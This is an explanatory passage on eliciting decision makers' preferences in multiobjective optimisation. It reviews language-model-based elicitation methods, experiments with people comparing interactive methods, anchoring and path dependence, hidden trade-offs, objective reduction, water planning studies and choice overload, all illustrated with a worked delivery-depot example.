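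*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that need only a written request from the user. In LISTEN-U, a language model converts the request into weights, then revises them after seeing which option scores best. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a winner from each of several random batches, then picks a winner among those. If the depot manager writes that she cannot spend more than 15,000 euros but wants lower emissions, LISTEN-T can return B, but LISTEN-U never can because it uses a weighted sum.

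Jovine and colleagues tested LISTEN-U and LISTEN-T on real preferences. For flights, headphones and university exam timetables, an experienced person wrote a request and separately ranked the 11 to 16 most relevant options. Both mostly did better than simple alternatives, such as asking the language model to rank everything at once. Removing the strict limits, such as the budget, from the headphones request sharply improved LISTEN-U's results but left LISTEN-T's about the same.

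Other people also received the requests, with four attempts per task. Their first choices were often missing from the experienced person's list. This suggests that the requests left out much of what their writers wanted. A newer language model might misread fewer requests, but it cannot recover preferences that the requests omit.

In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the user answers questions in free text. A language model turns the answers into pairwise judgements, a Gaussian process learns from those, and expected improvement selects the next plans to try. One sentence can replace several comparisons. For example, "I can't spend more than 15,000 euros" puts both A and B ahead of C if only C exceeds that budget. Across ten test problems, one message per round could do better than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, although the advantage shrank in later rounds.

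No people took part in these tests. In the main experiments, the same language model, Llama 3.3, acted as both the interpreter and the decision maker. The decision maker's instructions described its true value function, so it could explain its preferences well. A person who already had such a description would have little need for the method, so the results probably overstate how many comparisons a message can replace.

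Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, tested a related system on people. The optimiser proposes several designs, and a language model picks the one that best fits the designer's request and explains why. Users felt more in control than when the system led the search. They also matched the results of an earlier method, in which designers set explicit limits on the search, and needed less mental effort to do so.

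### What a simulated decision maker leaves out

Simulated decision makers take little time or money to use, and the experimenter knows which plan is best for them. They are useful for ruling out poor algorithms, because a method that fails with an ideal user is unlikely to work with a real one.

Simulations cannot test learning or fatigue, however. In the formula for P(x over y), the probability of an answer depends only on the values of the two plans and σ. Seeing C never changes what a simulated manager thinks a tonne is worth, so simulations cannot measure the benefit of a method that teaches people about trade-offs. Her hundredth answer is as reliable as her first, and she does not become anchored to the first plan she sees. Programmers could make σ grow with every question or let u drift, but the results would then depend on the rates they chose, and only experiments with people can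 show what those rates should be.

Chen and colleagues faced this problem in their simulations. They wrote rules that moved the bounds towards a known ideal plan, and represented the extra confidence from C-MoSH by making some moves 5 per cent larger. They first counted moving a bound as twice the effort of a pairwise choice, but the times from the user study suggested it was three times the effort. When they reran two of the simulations with effort based on those times, the full method still came first. It scored 0.99 against 0.77 for pairwise questions in brachytherapy, but only 0.99 against 0.97 in truss design.

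Experiments in which real people pursue goals set by the experimenter can measure effort and error, because the participants who chose jobs or magazine covers could get tired and make mistakes. But their goals stayed fixed, so these studies can't test whether a method helps people learn what they want. To test that, researchers need participants with a stake in the result, like the Amsterdam traffic experts, and have to ask about their preferences before and after they use the method.

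## What have experiments comparing these methods on people found?

Few experiments on these methods have involved more than one person. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) reviewed 48 experiments. Thirty of them used human decision makers, but 18 of those had only one, often an author of the paper. Where several people took part, they were usually students or university staff. Three experiments compared an interactive method with an a posteriori one, and all three used a formula or a program in place of a person.

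Most experiments with people compare one interactive method with another. They can show which questions people find easy and which results they are happy with, but not whether it is better to ask people for their preferences before, during or after the optimisation.

### Three interactive methods and 164 students

In a 2024 experiment at the University of Málaga, 164 economics and business students looked for the best balance between social, economic and environmental sustainability. Each used one of three methods. Sixty-four used E-NAUTILUS, in which every objective improves at each step, 44 used NIMBUS, in which people classify the objectives, and 56 used the reference point method, in which people state the values they want.

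The students received a description of the problem two weeks earlier, so they had time to think about what they wanted. During and after the search, they rated statements about the method, mostly on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and explained some of their answers in writing.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own performance (1–7) | 5.21 | 5.49 | 4.79 |
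| Restarted from the beginning | 9.4% | 43.2% | 18% |
| Stopped because they had a satisfactory solution | 50 of 64 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 56 |
| Final solution was similar to the one they had imagined | 26 of 64 | 17 of 44 | 7 of 56 |
| Some solution surprised them | 44 of 64 | 19 of 44 | 36 of 56 |
| Average time in minutes | 16.1 | 14.1 | 13.5 |

E-NAUTILUS was the easiest to use. Its users rated their effort at 3.84, compared with 4.60 for the reference point method, and their frustration at 3.51, compared with 4.22 for NIMBUS. They also felt the least tired, although they spent the most time. All of them completed at least four rounds, while about 45 per cent of NIMBUS users and 36 per cent of reference point users stopped before the fourth. This may be because the number of rounds in E-NAUTILUS is set in advance, and the times for all methods include answering the questionnaire. Even so,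 time was a poor guide to effort, as Chen and colleagues' study of magazine covers also found.

NIMBUS users were nevertheless the most satisfied with their final solution and the most convinced that it was the best. The researchers attribute this to NIMBUS making people aware of the trade-offs around the final solution and letting them fine-tune it, whereas E-NAUTILUS spares them the trade-offs. At the depot, a manager using E-NAUTILUS would reach B through a series of improvements, without having to turn down A or C. With NIMBUS, she might ask for C to become cheaper, see what that does to emissions, and try again. This takes more work but gives her better reason to believe that B suits her.

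One less flattering explanation is that people may value a result more because they had to work for it. Many NIMBUS users also discarded at least one attempt, so they were rating a solution they had had more than one chance to find. The researchers suspect that some restarted because they did not understand the rule that at least one objective must be allowed to get worse. Eight E-NAUTILUS users stopped because they had completed the planned rounds, which is no reason to trust the result.

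The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not analyse which solutions the students chose. NIMBUS users may have been more confident without having chosen better solutions.

The reference point method did worst on most measures. Sixteen of its 56 users stopped for reasons the researchers classed as failure or miscellaneous, such as not reaching a good compromise or not being able to apply the method. One wrote that the program did not work well and that they could not change the results. The students seem to have struggled to decide which three desired values would lead to a better solution, even though typing them in is easy. This supports the earlier worry that the method gives people freedom but little help in using it.

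Of the E-NAUTILUS users, 69 per cent were surprised by a solution, compared with 43 per cent of NIMBUS users and 64 per cent of those using the reference point method. A chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance alone. It isn't clear which figure is best, because NIMBUS users may have understood the problem well enough to expect what they saw, or they may have explored less of the Pareto front.

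The researchers conclude that people should begin with a method like E-NAUTILUS, so they can explore without getting tired, and finish with one like NIMBUS. This is sensible, but nobody in the experiment used the two in sequence. Switching might confuse people, or make them face uncomfortable trade-offs again when they thought they had finished.

Other limits matter more for the question of timing. The students weren't responsible for the result, and almost all the evidence is self-reported. Each group had its own session, so differences between the sessions could look like differences between the methods. Above all, there was no a priori or a posteriori condition, so we don't know whether students choosing from a table of Pareto-optimal solutions would have been happier than any of the three groups.

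### What people prefer after trying both

People who use only one method have nothing to compare it with when they rate it. *Designing empirical experiments to compare interactive multiobjective optimization methods* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that avoided this by having 16 students and researchers use both NIMBUS and the reference point method, half of them starting with NIMBUS. Each played a Finnish policymaker facing a similar sustainability problem.

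None of the differences in the participants' ratings was statistically significant. But when the experimenters asked them to compare the methods directly, 13 of the 16 said they would rather use NIMBUS again, and 13 said they had learned more about the problem with it. Nine found the reference point method easier. Ten preferred the solution they had reached with NIMBUS and six preferred the one from the other method, a split that could easily be due to chance.

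Both experiments found that people can prefer the result of a method that they do not find the easiest, but the findings differ on whether NIMBUS or the reference point method takes more thought. The 16 participants in one experiment rated the mental activity at 4.88 for NIMBUS and 3.81 for the reference point method, but in Málaga the reference point method scored highest, at 4.83. With only 16 people, the first result could be noise. The participants also differed. Half of the 16 had a master's degree and three had a doctorate, while the Málaga students were 19 years old on average. A method that gives little guidance may suit people who already know what to try.

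### The older experiments

Experiments with people began soon after the first interactive methods appeared. In *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*, Wallenius (1975) had business students and managers from industry (18 of each, according to Afsar and colleagues' review) plan production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company. They used three methods: STEM; a method by Arthur Geoffrion, in which they stated rates of trade-off; and trial and error, in which they entered the objective values they wanted. Trial and error is a good baseline because a formal method isn't worth learning unless it works better.

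Ram Narasimhan and Shawnee Vickery's 1988 experiment compared two ways of expressing preferences, the Zionts–Wallenius method and the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from judgements of relative importance. According to Afsar and colleagues, 28 students used both methods to allocate resources among three objectives. The students rated their satisfaction, the insight they had gained and how well each method captured their preferences.

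Scores from this period are hard to interpret. According to *Designing empirical experiments*, such studies typically reported means or medians without the exact questions, so nobody can repeat the experiments or know what a satisfaction score of 6 referred to. Buchanan (1994), in *An experimental evaluation of interactive MCDM methods and the decision making process*, went further than most by having 24 management students solve two completely different problems with three methods. Their preferences among the methods varied significantly.

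Some evidence suggests that people like methods with little structure. In *Experimental consideration of preference in decision making under certainty* (1995), students worked on a problem with three objectives, using a technique that let them search freely and the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the direct weighting method that Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had taught their students. Both matched the participants' own overall rankings of the alternatives better than other techniques did, but the participants preferred the free search.

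In the same experiment, a value function could describe how some students ranked the alternatives, but not how others did. If an analyst builds a value function for someone in the second group, the formula will be precise but won't fit that person's preferences. The paper therefore suggests finding out which group a person belongs to before choosing a method, at least for problems with few objectives.

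### Did any experiment vary only the timing?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of timing. Wallenius, Buchanan and the Málaga researchers compared methods that all ask for preferences during the search. Narasimhan and Vickery came closer, because the analytic hierarchy process can supply weights before optimisation. But its questions also differ from those in the Zionts–Wallenius method, so a difference in satisfaction could come from either the timing or the wording. The 1995 comparison and its successor, Corner and Buchanan's *Capturing decision maker preference* (1997), which added the Zionts–Wallenius method, have the same problem.

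*Comparative evaluation of prior versus progressive articulation of preference in bicriterion optimization* (Klein, Moskowitz and Ravindran, 1986) is the closest test. Management students chose an acceptance sampling plan, a rule for deciding from a sample whether to accept a batch of goods. Each student used both an a priori method, in which the experimenters first measured the student's utility function, and an interactive method based on paired comparisons.

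The students preferred the solutions from the interactive method and found that method easier to use and understand, but the a priori method gave them more insight into the structure of the problem. This is some evidence against the usual argument that interactive methods are better because people learn from them. Answering careful questions about their own values may itself teach people something, whereas someone who only picks the better of two plans can reach a good one without working out why it is good. Klein and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches.

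Even here, the timing and the type of question changed together. The newer studies by Chen and colleagues and Niwa and colleagues also changed what people had to say or who led the search.

A cleaner test would ask every participant the same question, which at the depot could be what cost and level of emissions they want. One group would answer once and receive the resulting plan. Another could revise their request as often as they liked. A third would see the whole Pareto set before making a request. If all three groups used the same solver and screen, any difference in the chosen plans would come from when people answered and what they had seen by then. The experimenters should also let everyone compare their final plan with all the alternatives, since people's satisfaction with a plan means little if they haven't seen the other options.

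### How the procedure changes the answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial piece of information. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested whether people's final solutions depended on where the search began. Eighty-four students, in four groups of 21, worked on a production problem with three objectives. The starting point anchored students who used the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect on those who used free search.

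Buchanan and Corner suggest that the structure of a method affects how strongly it anchors people. This is plausible, because a few cautious answers can keep a person near the starting point with the Zionts–Wallenius method, while free search lets them jump anywhere. But finding a significant effect with the Zionts–Wallenius method and not with free search does not prove that one anchors people more than the other, because the effect in free search may have been only a little smaller.

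A priori methods are also prone to anchoring. Rezaei's *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* found signs of it when students gave direct ratings and swing weights. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) studied 320 people to examine the effect of the starting point in midvalue splitting, a way of drawing a curved score. To draw the depot's emissions score, an analyst asks which level between 20 and 6 tonnes divides the improvement into two equally valuable parts. If the analyst starts by suggesting the midpoint, 13 tonnes, the answer may move towards it, which would make the score closer to a straight line.

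The order of the questions can also matter. In the even swaps method, the analyst changes a plan's value on one objective and asks what change on another would leave the plan as attractive as before. The analyst repeats this to make the plans equal on one objective after another, until one plan is clearly best.

Suppose the depot manager is choosing between A, at 10,000 euros and 20 tonnes, and C, at 20,000 euros and 6 tonnes, and a tonne is worth about 893 euros to her. There are at least two ways to proceed:

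- The analyst cuts A's emissions to 6 tonnes and asks how much the plan could then cost. Her consistent answer would be 22,500 euros, so C is better. If she says 19,000, the altered A beats C and she ends up with A.
- The analyst cuts C's cost to 10,000 euros and asks how much it could then emit. Her consistent answer would be about 17.2 tonnes. If she says 15, the altered C still beats A and she ends up with C.

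In both cases, she accepts too small a loss in return for the gain. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, has this effect. So does scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to an objective when the answer has to be in its units. Here, both biases favour whichever plan the analyst altered.

Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found such path dependence in an experiment, where different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices. This happened because these two biases accumulated over successive swaps. Errors too small to change the choice individually can therefore change it when they add up.

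The analyst can also make two biases partly cancel by making C dirtier and asking how much cheaper it would have to become. Loss aversion then leads the manager to demand more compensation, while scale compatibility leads her to demand less. *System debiasing*, a set of slides from Aalto University, recommends looking for sequences of steps in which biases offset each other instead of trying to remove every bias from every step. It also says that evidence about whole procedures is scarce because researchers cannot use real decision makers as test subjects, and taking even students through a complete process is cumbersome.

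### Is a changed preference an error or learning?

Interactive methods are meant to let people change their minds, so a changed preference is not in itself a sign of bias. An unchanged preference can be hard to interpret too. *Designing empirical experiments* reports that two participants liked their reference point solution because it kept the values they wanted for objectives they had chosen beforehand, and calls this anchoring. It might be, but someone who has thought about what matters and sticks to it after seeing the alternatives could be right.

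The reason for the change matters. When the manager asks for 12,000 euros and then accepts 20,000, she has learned something relevant if she changed her mind after discovering how much C reduces emissions, but not if she did so because the program happened to show her C first.

Random starting points help to tell these apart. Suppose an experimenter randomly picks half of a large group of managers to start at A and starts the rest at C. The two halves begin with the same preferences on average, so if those who start at A end up with cheaper plans, the procedure caused the difference. This doesn't prove that they were anchored, since the managers who started at A may never have seen C. To check, the experimenter can show everyone both plans at the end and let them change their choice. If the difference disappears, the managers lacked information, and the software should show the extremes earlier.

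Repeated runs provide evidence about a single person. If the manager first says she wants A but then chooses C from several different starting points, the change looks like learning. If each run ends near where it started, anchoring is more likely. If the results vary without any pattern, she may be careless, nearly indifferent between the plans, or lack a settled preference. The runs should be some time apart, because otherwise she may repeat her last answer from memory. The many restarts with NIMBUS in Málaga can't substitute for such runs, because users restarted when they were dissatisfied or confused, not at random.

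Repeating the questions would also help explain contradictory answers. *Choice behavior in interactive multiple-criteria decision making* (1990) describes management students who used free search on two realistic problems. They persistently made intransitive choices, forming cycles that no value function allows. A person who changed her mind halfway through could produce such a cycle once, but learning would be a poor explanation if the cycle recurred when the experimenter repeated the questions.

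The students in that experiment also settled on a solution unexpectedly quickly. Afsar and colleagues note that real users of interactive methods stop after surprisingly few rounds too, perhaps because giving something up at every step is stressful. A better check than whether someone has stopped is to show them the final plans from different runs side by side, without saying where each came from, and ask them to choose again. Some radiotherapy studies have similarly asked physicians to choose between treatment plans without knowing how each was made.

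## Do these methods reveal conflicts that people had not noticed?

A hidden conflict is a trade-off between things the decision maker cares about of which she was unaware when she stated her preferences. She can miss it in three ways:

- The model contains both things as objectives, but a single score combines them and she sees only the total.
- She knows that two objectives conflict, but not that the conflict is mild among some plans and severe among others.
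- The model leaves out one of the two things.

Each approach gives her different chances to notice.

| Approach | Conflict inside a score | Conflict that varies in severity | Conflict with something left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A priori | Only if she compares the plans that different weights give | No, because she sees one plan | If a question in the interview reminds her of it |
| A posteriori | Yes, if the screen shows every objective separately | Yes, across the whole front | Not from the objective values |
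| Interactive | Yes, when improving one objective makes another worse | Near the plans she visits | If she rejects a plan for a reason the model lacks |

### A concern that the model leaves out

Suppose the depot's neighbours complain about vans leaving at night, and somebody counts the night deliveries that each plan needs in a week.

| Plan | Cost (thousand euros) | Emissions (tonnes) | Night deliveries |
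|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 35 |
| D | 16 | 18 | 2 |

B still beats D on cost and emissions, but it needs ten night deliveries and D needs two. No plan dominates D any more, so all four plans are Pareto-optimal. The earlier front of A, B and C was correct for two objectives, but it left out D, so displaying it better would not have revealed D. With those objectives, the reference point method would not have returned D either, because it returns only Pareto-optimal plans.

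Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, warned that when a model omits part of the problem, the best plan may be among those it classes as inferior. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, add that analysts cannot simply write a more complete model, because some issues are qualitative, unknown or not revealed by the decision makers. But many plans are often nearly equal on the modelled issues while calling for drastically different actions, and some of them may be much better on the issues nobody modelled. The computer should therefore look for good plans that differ from one another, including plans outside the Pareto front.

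Their method is called Hop, Skip and Jump (HSJ). It starts from one good plan, sets slightly relaxed limits Tᵢ on the objectives, and searches within them for a plan that shares as little as possible with the plans already found:

minimise the sum of xⱼ over all j in K, subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ Tᵢ for every i, and x ∈ S

Here xⱼ is how much the plan uses element j, such as a van, a route or a plot of land, and K lists the elements that earlier plans used. Suppose the depot's analyst starts from plan B and sets limits of 16,000 euros and 18 tonnes, which only B and D meet. The solver avoids B's vans and routes and returns D. The manager sees from D's timetable that nearly all the vans leave by day, and remembers the neighbours.

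The method found D without any data on noise, but partly by luck. With a cost limit of 15,000 euros it would have missed D, and a plan with different vans could have been just as noisy. The manager also has to see the timetable, because D looks strictly worse than B on a screen that shows only cost and emissions.

Chang, Brill and Hopkins later described other ways to generate such plans, including a random method, and tried them on planning a wastewater treatment system. Energy planners use the same idea to look for near-optimal alternatives.

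### Conflicts inside the model

Adding night deliveries to the model does little to reveal a conflict if the analyst then combines them with emissions in a single score. Suppose an "environmental score" adds up each plan's distance from the best value on both objectives, with each distance measured as a share of that objective's range, so that lower scores are better. C scores 0.87 and D scores 0.86, although C emits a third as much as D and needs 17 times as many night deliveries. Since D is also cheaper, it now dominates C, and the plan with the lowest emissions drops off the front.

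The payoff table can reveal such conflicts without extra runs. Here it lists A as the cheapest plan, C as the cleanest and D as the quietest. It also shows that A is the dirtiest and noisiest plan, so cost conflicts with both other objectives. But the table leaves out B, and it gives only an average cost of reducing noise. Going from A to D costs 6,000 euros and removes 38 night deliveries, or about 158 euros per delivery removed.

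Local trade-off rates give the price between neighbouring plans:

rate from x to y = (cost of y − cost of x) / (night deliveries of x − night deliveries of y)

Moving from A to B costs about 133 euros for each night delivery avoided, and moving from B to D costs 250 euros, so the conflict becomes more severe as the depot gets quieter. Kasprzyk (2010) describes the same general pattern, in which small increases in cost reduce error a great deal at first, but later reductions require large increases. The depot's emissions follow the opposite pattern, since each tonne saved costs less from B to C than from A to B.

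With three objectives, a rate of exchange between two of them can mislead unless the analyst also reports the change in the third. Going from A to B also saves four tonnes, so attributing all 4,000 euros to the change in night deliveries overstates the cost of reducing noise. Going from B to D adds two tonnes, so the figure of 250 euros understates that cost.

A single correlation for the whole set can hide the conflict. Among plans A, B and D, every quieter plan costs more. But C is both expensive and noisy, and including it brings the correlation between cost and night deliveries to about −0.14, which makes the two look almost unrelated.

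### How leaving out an objective can hide a conflict

Extra objectives also make the choice harder, so Brockhoff and Zitzler (2007) asked whether a decision maker needs all of them. In *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2009), they propose a general notion of conflict between sets of objectives and give exact and heuristic algorithms for finding a smaller set.

The basic idea is that an objective is redundant if leaving it out does not change which plans dominate which. If leaving it out does make one plan appear to dominate another, the error is the amount by which the apparent winner is worse on the missing objective. The depot gives these results:

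| Objective left out | Plan that disappears | Largest error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | 1.00 |
| Emissions | C | 0.86 |
| Night deliveries | D | 0.21 |

None of the three objectives is redundant. But an analyst who tolerates errors of up to a quarter of the range would drop night deliveries as an objective, because the error is eight deliveries out of a range of 38. Plan D would then disappear again, even though it would be the only legal plan if the city allowed at most five night deliveries a week.

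The result also depends on which plans the analyst tests. Suppose she computes the front for cost and emissions, then counts the night deliveries in plans A, B and C to test whether night deliveries matter. None of these plans dominates another with or without the new objective, so the error is zero and the objective looks redundant. Apart from ties, any third objective would look redundant in this test, because the front excludes plans that are dominated on cost and emissions, and only those plans could have produced an error.

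Even a correct reduction preserves only the list of candidates. A manager who chose C for its low emissions might switch to B on learning that C needs 35 night deliveries and B needs ten. *Offline and Online Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* demonstrates reduction during the search and at the decision step, with radar waveform design as one example. Reduction during the search can save computing time, and the analyst can restore the missing values afterwards, but reduction at the decision step may remove the values the manager needs.

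### Explaining which goal to relax

The manager may know that her objectives conflict and still not know which one to relax. Suppose she uses the reference point method and sets goals of 15,000 euros, 12 tonnes of emissions and two night deliveries. She gets B, which has ten night deliveries, and wants fewer. Raising the cost goal to 20,000 euros, which is probably what she would try, gives her B again. Relaxing the emissions goal to 18 tonnes gives her D.

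*Enhancing the decision-support capabilities of interactive multiobjective optimization with explainability* (Misitano, 2024) presents R-XIMO, a method that estimates how each goal affected each objective of the solution. It uses SHAP values, a tool for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, which is based on a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among players.

A simplified version works as follows at the depot. Start with the nadir values as goals, replace them one at a time with the manager's own, and record the night deliveries in the plan that the solver returns after each replacement. Then average each goal's effect over all six possible orders:

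- The cost goal lowers the number of night deliveries by 4.2.
- The emissions goal raises it by 12.3.
- The night delivery goal lowers it by 8.2.

The emissions goal is therefore the one to relax. Knowing this is useful because the manager had no obvious reason to connect clean vans with noise. Chen and colleagues' C-MoSH gives similar help more directly, by relaxing a limit itself.

Misitano's other two methods express their explanations as rules. INFRINGER learns a person's preferences as readable rules, and XLEMOO describes what the solutions that match those preferences have in common. A rule about which vans the plans use might remind the manager of something the model omits. SHAP values for the modelled objectives cannot do this.

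The tests so far are small. Misitano and his colleagues tested R-XIMO numerically and in a case study with a real decision maker, and found its explanations sound. Misitano calls the thesis a collection of ideas and their proofs of concept. Numerical tests can show that following the advice improves the chosen objective, but not whether people come to understand the conflict or merely follow the advice.

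### Water planners who saw more objectives

Water planning provides better evidence about people. In *Managing population and drought risks using many-objective water portfolio planning under uncertainty*, Kasprzyk, Reed and colleagues (2009) studied a city in Texas's Lower Rio Grande Valley, where irrigation takes 85 per cent of the water. An active market lets the city buy permanent rights, options and leases. They simulated ten years of supply under four strategies for combining these, with up to six objectives.

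*Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives* (Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka, 2015) uses the same case to show that models with fewer, combined objectives can bias decisions. It draws on Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining several people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The analogy is loose, because a weighted sum uses measured amounts and Arrow's theorem concerns rankings. But the practical warning is sound, because one concern inside a composite can decide the design without anyone intending it, as the depot's environmental score shows. *Many-objective optimization and visual analytics reveal key trade-offs for London's water supply* (Matrosov, Huskova and colleagues, 2015) also concludes that looking for the cheapest plan that is reliable enough can bias decisions.

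These studies show that the model's answer changes. In *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling tested whether people's choices change too. In June 2016, nine managers and technical staff from six utilities planned for an imaginary utility. They saw 20 plans, scored on how much new storage each would build and how much available water it would fail to use, and picked two for further study. They then saw the same 20 plans with two more objectives: how much water the utility would take from other users or save through conservation, and how much would remain in storage at the end of winter.

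Seven of the nine managers changed at least one of their two choices. Four replaced both plans and three replaced one, so 11 of the 18 choices changed. Evidently, some plans that had looked good on two objectives were less attractive on four. However, nobody saw the two-objective screen twice, so some changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The stakes were also low, since the managers were only choosing plans to examine further.

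Smith and colleagues also say that the managers' choices diverged as they received more information. Their counts only partly support this. The managers picked seven different plans when there were two objectives and five when there were four. The number rose to 10 and then 12 after the researchers added a fifth objective, the number of years with restrictions on water use, but they changed the assumed climate at the same time.

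The utility's limit on water restrictions conflicted more severely with its other objectives as warming increased. Its policy allowed restrictions in at most five years out of 25. With 1°C of warming, many plans needed restrictions in only two years, and seven managers saw no reason to accept more. With 4°C, no plan needed fewer than five, and every plan that met the policy required large sacrifices on at least two other objectives. Three managers kept to the policy, four accepted one or two extra years, and two accepted nine years of restrictions. A board that had set the five-year limit with the milder climate in mind would not have known that keeping to it at 4°C would require such sacrifices.

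### Seeing a trade-off and understanding it

The Colorado managers were surprised that very similar plans could perform so differently. Many of the 164 students in Málaga were also surprised, but surprise can come from confusion or a faulty model as well as from learning something. One manager's utility had already used a multi-objective optimisation algorithm, and some of the surprising trade-offs it produced were real while others were model errors. People can also read a trade-off correctly from a screen without understanding its consequences. Managers from the two utilities with experience of the method said that many of their staff needed the results explained again at each monthly meeting.

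The way an objective is defined can also hide what is at stake. Suppose one policy for running a reservoir causes 10 million euros of flood damage every year, while another causes none in 99 years out of 100 and 800 million in the remaining year. The second policy's expected damage is only 8 million a year, so it looks better by that measure. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) optimised four reservoirs on the Red River in Vietnam for hydropower, farming and the protection of Hanoi, and found that minimising expected flood damage may fail to prevent severe floods. They recommend optimising under several definitions of the objectives and comparing the results.

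Uncertainty can mislead in the same way. *Many-objective reservoir policy identification and refinement to reduce institutional myopia* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2014) found that the baseline policy for the Conowingo Dam in the United States, which considered only historical inflows, greatly overestimated how reliably the dam could meet competing demands. A manager could therefore have read a chart of those estimates correctly and still expected too much water.

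One way to test understanding is to ask for a prediction. If the depot manager understands her front, she can say before the solver runs that a limit of five night deliveries will lead to D, which adds 2,000 euros and two tonnes to B's totals. She would have to ask the neighbours what eight fewer night deliveries are worth.

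## Does a large set of alternatives overload the person choosing?

More plans and more objectives can reveal conflicts, but they also give the depot manager more to read and compare. Choice overload occurs when having more options makes a decision worse or harder, or leaves the person less satisfied with it. Planning software can also tire people in other ways, so it helps to consider separately the number of alternatives, the number of objectives that describe each one, and the number of questions the person has to answer.

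Suppose the depot has five objectives and 157 Pareto-optimal plans. With an a posteriori method, the manager chooses once from a table of 785 numbers. With NIMBUS, she would see at most 200 numbers over ten rounds of up to four new plans each, but she would have to classify all five objectives in every round, making 50 judgements in total. Extra objectives add to the work under both methods and usually enlarge the Pareto set.

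*High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds a person's favourite item by asking questions that each show only some of the item's attributes. Showing more attributes at once reduces the number of questions, because each answer provides more information, but makes each question harder. The paper uses seven attributes per question, citing research on how many items people can comfortably process. Seven seems a reasonable starting point, though a limit based on what people can hold in mind may be too strict when the numbers stay visible on a screen.

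### Jams, chocolates and the average effect

Psychologists have mostly used consumer goods to study how the number of alternatives affects choice. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiments in 2000. In an upscale grocery shop, they set out either 6 or 24 exotic jams for tasting and gave every visitor to the table a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of them bought a jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

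In another of their experiments, people chose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed the choice more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those with 6. As payment, 12 per cent of those with 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48 per cent of those with 6.

These effects are large. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation, is 0.77 for the jams and 0.88 for the chocolates. But other researchers had trouble reproducing them. Benjamin Scheibehenne's thesis, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, reports three replications with 850 participants in total, none of which found an effect.

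*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), with positive values indicating overload. On average, a larger set made people neither less satisfied nor less likely to choose. But the results varied much more than chance would explain, and overload was greater in published articles than in unpublished manuscripts.

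Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and looked for what separates the experiments that find overload from those that don't. They identified four conditions that make it more likely:

- The set of options is complex.
- The decision task is difficult.
- The person is unsure of their own preferences.
- The person mainly wants to save effort.

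Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of having more options was significant. This is compatible with an average near zero, because overload in some experiments can cancel out benefits in others. Some of the experiments in the 2010 analysis show such a split:

| What people chose | Easier condition | Effect (d) | Harder condition | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 1 attribute | −0.12 | 6 attributes | 0.81 |
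| MP3 players | 4 attributes | −0.28 | 9 attributes | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | had an ideal in mind | −0.36 | had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Chocolates | no time pressure | 0.08 | time pressure | 1.21 |

The experiments with pencils and MP3 players are the most relevant to planning because they suggest that a long list becomes a problem mainly when each item has many attributes. However, the evidence is thin because the experiments were small and each difference between the two experimental conditions is only about 1.7 to 2.5 times its standard error. Scheibehenne also tested several of the proposed conditions for overload in six laboratory experiments with 595 people and could rule out most of them as explanations. Chernev and colleagues' list is therefore more useful for identifying a risk of overload than for predicting whether it will occur.

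### How a Pareto front differs from a shelf of jams

A Pareto set always meets one condition for overload, the lack of an easy choice. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that a choice is easy, however many options there are, if one option is clearly best or most are clearly worse than another. Pareto optimisation removes exactly the plans that are easy to reject. If the depot manager starts with 1,000 plans and the solver leaves 157, she has fewer to read, but choosing any one of them over another means giving something up.

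Expertise should help her. In the 2010 analysis, people with expertise or clear prior preferences benefited from larger sets, and the overload effect was lower for them by about 0.50. But a manager who has run the depot for ten years can know deliveries and van costs well and still be unable to say in advance what a tonne of emissions is worth. A posteriori methods are meant for people in that position, and their uncertainty about their preferences makes overload more likely.

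The plans on a two-objective front also have an order, unlike jams on a shelf. If the software sorts them from lowest to highest cost, emissions fall down the list. If the manager's preference rises to a single peak along the list and then falls, she can compare the two middle plans, discard the half containing the one she likes less, and repeat. This finds her favourite of 128 plans in seven comparisons, and doubling the list adds only one more.

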